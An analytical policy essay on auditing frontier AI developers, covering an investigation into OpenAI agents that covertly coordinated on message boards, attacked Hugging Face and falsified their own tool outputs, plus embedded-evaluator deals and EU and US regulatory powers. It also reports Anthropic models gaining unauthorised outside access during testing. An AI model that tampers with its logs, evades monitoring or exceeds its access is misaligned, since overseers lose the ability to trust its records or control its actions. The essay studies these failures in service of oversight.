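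OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. A regulator can therefore learn a lot about one attack from the investigation, but not how long the wider problem lasted or whether it is over.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't put the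 same model in a slightly different situation to see whether it misbehaved again.

OpenAI didn't pay for the work but gave the investigators free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. It could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they pointed out in the text.

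### Checking that the records were complete

For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how the attackers behaved but not what share of the agents joined in.

After the investigators pointed out this limitation in a draft, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. These came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this larger set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it.

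This check is a good way to tackle what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. If OpenAI had withheld awkward transcripts, some messages would have had no matching transcript. But a sample of 100 gives only a rough answer. Even if the investigators had traced every message in it, the rule of three would allow for up to 3% of all messages having no matching transcript. OpenAI also supplied both sets of records, and a company determined to deceive could have removed the messages along with the transcripts. The check also can't reveal agents that communicated only in other places, although the investigators think those places carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

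### Falsified transcripts and unreliable readers

An agent's transcript normally records each command the agent gives its tools and the output that comes back. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7%, some of the recorded outputs were false because the agents had tampered with them. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. But their automated search missed some known examples, so the true share is probably higher. Skilful tampering might also leave no trace in the transcript.

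The investigators argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable tampering, there would probably be some cases in between, and they saw none. This is a reasonable inference, but a separate copy of the logs that the agents couldn't reach would be much better evidence. The messages could also have been altered, because by the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July, agents had enough control of the system to edit or delete them fairly easily. The investigators think it unlikely that this made a material difference, but they can't rule it out. Auditors of AI systems have usually worried that a developer might alter the evidence, and after this case they have reason to ask whether the model could have altered it too.

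The investigators also couldn't read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of word-pieces. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of even one million word-pieces each. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. People checked what they could but often had to accept the agents' conclusions.

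These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

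GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected any. A future investigation could reduce this risk by giving a random sample of the transcripts to a model from another developer and having people read those the two models disagree on. The developer being investigated would have to let a competitor's model process its data, perhaps on isolated machines.

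Some findings are less exposed to these problems than others. It is clear that many agents used the message board, because the messages exist and the investigators could match a sample of them to transcripts. The investigators' explanation of why agents joined the attack depends more on AI summaries of selected passages. Outsiders can't recheck either kind of finding because the full transcripts are not public.

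### Were the investigators independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay is about Anthropic, but part of its argument also applies to the OpenAI investigation. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

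METR also needs good relations with AI companies to do its work, and a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, say they were conscious of this and that it affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on their drafts, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

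The investigators' admission supports the critics, because readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter without OpenAI's influence. But the investigators did report that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company, and they described the weaknesses of their own evidence at length, so it would be wrong to conclude that they simply wrote what OpenAI wanted. The influence probably matters most for emphasis, such as how severely to judge OpenAI, and least for facts that the company knows others could uncover.

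### The September pledges

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and that the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. The incident supports this argument, because OpenAI had never intended to release the main model in the attack.

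In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would go ahead without waiting for competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

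Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what more than 100 researchers and others thought such a pledge should involve. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want companies to accept at least five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
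- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms. The company can redact only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only through a process with a time limit.
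- The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, including METR and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from better access. But the conditions also restrict the evaluators. For example, a firm that sells AI companies other services on a large scale would be ineligible.

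According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording leaves a company considerable freedom, since an evaluator might spend a few weeks testing one model while an auditor examines the whole company against stated criteria. A regulator checking whether a company has kept its pledge should therefore ask for its contract with the auditor or evaluator, as well as the name of the firm.

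### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR had six people there and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

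By then METR was well into its first large assessment at the company, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

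METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. When METR measured progress using models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's, it got 1.4 times.

The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's main indicators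 implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version of the report would have had trouble reaching that conclusion.

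Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, particularly in a report about how to speed up AI research. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have interpreted it differently. It is still valuable for the public to have METR's word as well as Anthropic's.

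### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks they may well satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of what Altman promised.

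Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company's intentions. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that it hasn't happened when OpenAI's staff used the models, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including problems the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and query its checkpoints. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring systems.

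Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model had behaved like the one that attacked Hugging Face, it couldn't tell the public, but it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

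Goodfire studies how models work internally, and it will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work, and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much independent evidence about them.

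| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Redaction and publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Wijk and colleagues |
| METR at Anthropic, on the speed of AI research | Equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on it | Bot Mutiny; METR |
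| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | One public report; OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | Transluce |

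All of these companies can redact more than the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would allow, because "non-public" or "confidential" information covers much more than critical interests. Evaluators' access to staff is also disputed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

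Interviews can be much less informative when the company approves the list of interviewees. Suppose 5% of the relevant staff know that OpenAI switched off an important monitor for a week. An evaluator who interviews 15 of those staff at random has a 54% chance of meeting at least one person who knows. If the company chooses the 15, it can leave out everyone who knows. Employees may also be reluctant to volunteer the information if the company will hear about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that there are no established standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

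### Reporting what the evaluators could not assess

Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits of its work, including which questions it couldn't assess. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the agreement.

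A reader can't interpret an evaluator's report that it found no problems without knowing what access the evaluator had. Suppose Apollo reports that it found no sign of models working against OpenAI during internal use. That would be fairly strong evidence if Apollo had searched a random sample of all internal conversations. If it had seen only the conversations that OpenAI's monitors had already flagged, the result would be almost no evidence about what the monitors had missed. If Apollo also states that it asked for unflagged conversations and didn't get them, a regulator knows how little weight to give the result and what to ask OpenAI for next.

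The right also covers what Apollo hears from staff. Apollo can publish that information only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is correct. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The public might then learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something about its monitoring without learning what, which would still give a regulator or a board member a reason to ask.

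Apollo and OpenAI were already disputing the arrangement by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. If Meinke is right, even a clean result would support only a fraction of the claim about training and provide almost no evidence about demanding tests or internal use. Because Apollo can disclose the limits of its assessment, readers should at least be able to see this when the reports appear. Without that right, OpenAI could point to a four-month assessment by six outside experts and let people assume it had been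 thorough.

### How much assurance the arrangements provide

Evaluators work under such different terms that it is hard to say which arrangement is the most rigorous. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposed the four assurance levels in January 2026, partly to make such comparisons easier. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. Higher levels require deeper access and more checking of the company's statements against other evidence. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, auditors would check the company continuously and could rule out serious deception.

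The investigation of the Hugging Face incident fits best at the lowest level because it was brief and OpenAI defined the scope and supplied all the data. The investigators did some of the checking that a higher level requires by tracing random messages back to transcripts, but they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. Transluce's six-week pilot also belongs at the lowest level because it covers only selected tests on a few models.

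METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to the second level. Over 11 weeks, METR drew on several kinds of internal evidence and found a meaningful difference between the public and private versions of a report. But the work dealt with one subject, and an audit of the whole company would have to cover others, such as security. Apollo's assessment might reach a similar standard if Apollo gets access to training, testing and internal use, but it would fall well short if OpenAI limits it to part of one training run. None of the arrangements approaches the upper levels, because a company could probably hide a model or a set of logs from evaluators.

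The levels describe how much the auditor can know, which may be far more than the auditor can publish. METR saw enough at Anthropic to form its own view, but a reader of the redacted report has to rely on METR's judgement. A regulator with access to the private version would be in a much better position.

### Who pays, picks and trusts the evaluators

The simplest objection to outside evaluators is that their funding can create conflicts of interest. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict by refusing payment from the companies for these assessments. METR can afford to do this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update. Apollo Research's conflict-of-interest rules bar anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

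Evaluators find free computing harder to refuse. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident used about $67,000 worth of computing a day, and at that rate four months of work would cost more than $5 million. They also needed OpenAI to raise its usual limits on how fast they could use its models, and to switch off filters that interfered with their analysis of cyberattacks. Even an evaluator with plenty of its own money would depend on the company for changes like these.

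The company's power to choose its evaluators is probably a bigger problem than payment. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided whom to invite, on what subject and for how long, and can decide whether to invite them again. An evaluator that expects to need access in future has a reason to be tactful, even if it is unpaid. Admitting several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories recommend, helps only a little if the same company selects them all. A stronger arrangement would have a public body choose the evaluator and pay for the work from a levy on developers. Developers would still fund the evaluations, but they couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

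There is a practical case for letting companies choose their evaluators for now. Few people have the skills to investigate a leading AI model, and many of them know each other from studying or working together. Strict rules against social ties might exclude most of the people who could notice a flawed test. Companies may also share more with evaluators they trust. OpenAI twice gave the incident investigators additional data, which the investigators think greatly improved their report. But this trust benefits the public only if evaluators are willing to lose it by publishing something damaging. METR's statement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold is some evidence that they are.

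Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. This argument is stronger than the one about friendships. METR might agree with some of it, since *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The objection also weakens Amodei's comparison with banking. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change how it operates, and the bank can't send them home when it dislikes their questions. METR can describe a problem at Anthropic and tell the public that the company has hidden part of the evidence, but only someone with legal powers can make Anthropic hand that evidence over or act on it.

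## What the law lets regulators demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand information about a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude), test the model itself, order the developer to make changes, and impose fines. Its AI Office does most of this work. METR has no such legal power at Anthropic, and authorities in the United States and the UK have narrower powers or depend on developers' agreement.

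### From information requests to fines

The Commission's powers become more intrusive in steps. Under Article 91 it can request technical documents, summaries of training data and other information it needs to check whether a developer complies with the Act. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a developer can also offer commitments to deal with a risk. The Commission can make these legally binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases.

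Suppose a developer reports that its model can't help a beginner break into a hospital's computers. The AI Office could first request the test results behind this claim. If the tests were brief and badly designed, the Office could run its own. If its testers got working attack code from the model, it could order the developer to add safeguards and, if those failed, to withdraw the model.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. But the office can go straight to an evaluation when investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

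The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore an information request or deny access to a model. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101, which governs fines for developers of general-purpose models, sets the same 3% limit for refusals as for other breaches. The 1% limit comes from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities, among other things. The difference matters because a developer with a serious breach to hide might prefer to refuse access if the maximum fine for refusing were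 only a third as high.

### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code", but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2 of the regulation, the access the Commission requests may include:

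- access through an API
- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure used to host the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the regulation's list of access types is not exhaustive. As written, this covers black-box, grey-box and white-box access, so an evaluator could presumably use probes and fine-tuning as well as prompts. The regulation doesn't specify whether the Commission would receive a copy of the weights or have to use them on the developer's premises. It leaves such conditions to the decision requesting access.

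Access to the hosting infrastructure could help the Commission check whether the public gets the model it tested. An evaluator could check that the weights on the public servers match the tested ones and see which system prompts and filters are running. The evaluator would have to choose the servers and the time of the inspection, since a developer that chose them could prepare a few machines in advance.

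The Commission can also set a minimum speed for its access. If a developer allowed only ten requests a minute, 3,000 prompts would take five hours and 300,000 would take almost three weeks. The developer must not impose any limit, technical or otherwise, that materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. That should rule out filters that block an evaluator's questions about biology or cyberattacks, like those that prevented several organisations from fully testing Claude Fable 5.

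The most unusual provision lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's use of the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Without such logs, a developer can't easily copy Meta's tactic in Japan of fixing only what the regulator checks. But the developer would still know that an evaluation was under way and could provide a specially prepared model, so the Commission should also send some prompts through ordinary accounts.

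Article 2 of the regulation doesn't mention training data, logs of users' conversations or interviews with staff. The Commission could request data under Article 91, although a developer might dispute whether an entire dataset counts as "information". Neither Article 92 nor the regulation includes a power to question employees. The Commission can make a developer answer written questions, but lawyers may draft the answers. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spoke to nine OpenAI researchers because the company agreed.

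### How the rules protect developers

Developers have some protection against excessive or careless requests. Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must state the legal basis, reasons and deadline for its request. For example, the Commission would struggle to justify requesting a model's full weights if it only wanted to know whether a chatbot gives the right election date.

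The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it must consider whether they are independent. It looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at any contracts the expert has had with the developer or a competitor over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection is clearly justified.

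This rule could complicate the appointment of the most experienced evaluators. If the Commission wanted Apollo Research to evaluate an OpenAI model in 2027, it would have to take into account Apollo's recent agreement with OpenAI, and an agreement with Anthropic would count too. The rule doesn't automatically exclude evaluators with such contracts, and the Commission would have few candidates left if it did.

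A developer facing a fine gets the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to send a response of up to 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, and they can't share it with the developer. These limits protect, for example, a competitor that gave the Commission confidential evidence.

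The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission requested information about it in March 2027, it would have until March 2032. Further requests could extend this to September 2036 at the latest, not counting time spent in the EU's courts.

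In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the law, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

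The Commission's first major case may depend on whether these powers apply to a model that its developer never released. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

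The Act's text supports arguments both for and against applying it to unreleased models. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is put on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so it could argue that the Act doesn't apply to that model. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, release and use. The duty to address development risks would mean little if it began only at release.

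The interim measures also suggest that the Commission expects to act before release, since it couldn't otherwise keep a model off the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But an implementing regulation can't extend the Act's scope, so a court might have to decide whether the Act allows this.

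OpenAI's conduct is some evidence for the broader reading. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, although OpenAI may have done so only as a precaution. The Commission can also avoid part of the dispute because some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, and the company would have more trouble arguing that the Act doesn't cover that model. It is less clear which versions were available in Europe. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission declined to comment on this.

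### What the AI Office has done so far

Before August, the Commission could see a closed model only if the developer agreed. In the spring, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, but Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that once the Commission's powers began, it would secure access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

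The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. It fits Euractiv's report of 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, the date that appears in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

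More than 30 companies received information requests from the European Commission, which hasn't published the exact number or the names. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv reported that these requests were about copyright. They went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered earlier informal questions.

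The Commission asked a smaller group of leading developers about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. OpenAI's answer might include its agreements with Apollo and Transluce.

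A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine. A false answer may be harder to deal with because the Commission first has to discover that it is false. For example, if a developer says it monitors all internal use of its models, the Commission could ask for records from several randomly chosen days and look for gaps.

After the first round of requests, the Commission focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had attacked other organisations. On 11 September Regnier told them to get their models under control and said that the Commission could order a recall in extreme cases. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected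 the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a problem that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have themselves described.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information and that formal investigations could begin that month. Such requests are a preliminary step, although some October headlines described the EU as already investigating the companies.

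The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December. It could have begun one without saying so, but an open letter to EU leaders in November also treated evaluations as a future step. The signatories, who included Stuart Russell, wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the strictest duties currently depend on what developers declare about themselves.

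An evaluation would be a sensible next step in the agents' case. The outside investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. If the Act covers that model, the Commission could order OpenAI to restore it for testing. If OpenAI refused, it would have to explain to the Commission why restoring the model was impossible or unsafe.

### How many people do the checking

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in a written answer that the whole office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The figures of 36 and over 40 may count different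 groups or come from different dates.

METR needed about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff for 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic. At that rate, 36 people could run about 14 such studies at once if they did nothing else. But they also have to read the answers from more than 30 companies, supervise outside experts and prepare cases that would survive an appeal by some of the world's richest companies.

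The office is growing. Just before its powers began, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding an enforcement team, and Mätzler mentions a new lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that qualified outside evaluators are scarce, so the office can't simply hire them to cover the shortfall.

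With so few staff, the office has to choose which developers to scrutinise. Those that signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, can expect more trust and fewer questions from the Commission than those that didn't. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Meta didn't. Focusing on companies that didn't sign saves work, but it may direct attention away from the right companies, since both developers whose agents attacked other organisations in July had signed the code.

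### No right of access for independent researchers

Article 92 gives access only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. A university researcher who suspects that a model is dangerous can't use Article 92 to demand the weights, or even an unfiltered API. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets vetted researchers apply for data held by the largest platforms.

Researchers can still influence what the Commission examines. They can send evidence to the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to an evaluation, or apply to become one of the Commission's experts. The AI Office has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowing, and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. None of this guarantees that anyone will follow up a researcher's concern. Researchers who become experts must keep developers' secrets, so the public may hear less about an official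 evaluation than about METR's voluntary work at Anthropic.

The AI Office is considering whether embedded evaluators could fill some of the gap. It will hold a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* covers what evaluators should be able to see, how to settle disputes about the scope of their work, and when a developer may redact or delay a report. Apollo and OpenAI are already arguing about scope. The workshop will only gather opinions and won't oblige any developer to admit evaluators.

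### Reports and audits under US state laws

American states have focused on making developers publish and report information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may reveal problems that a developer leaves out of its reports.

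California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state therefore receives some information about models that the public can't yet use, but the developer writes the summary, and the law gives officials no right to test the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California allows 15 days for such reports. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The EU's maximum is 3%.

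Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and could give outsiders in the United States a legal basis for examining a developer's records, not just its reports. How much they reveal will depend on what the auditors can see and who chooses them.

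### Federal pressure without a federal AI law

The US federal government can get access to models before release, though developers' participation is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Developers have reason to doubt how voluntary this is. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, describes the result as a licensing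 system in practice.

Export controls can stop a developer from distributing a model, but they don't by themselves entitle officials to inspect it. They can help officials gain access indirectly, because a developer that fears a blocked launch is more likely to let the government test its model. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that passed was tested thoroughly or only questioned through an API for a few hours.

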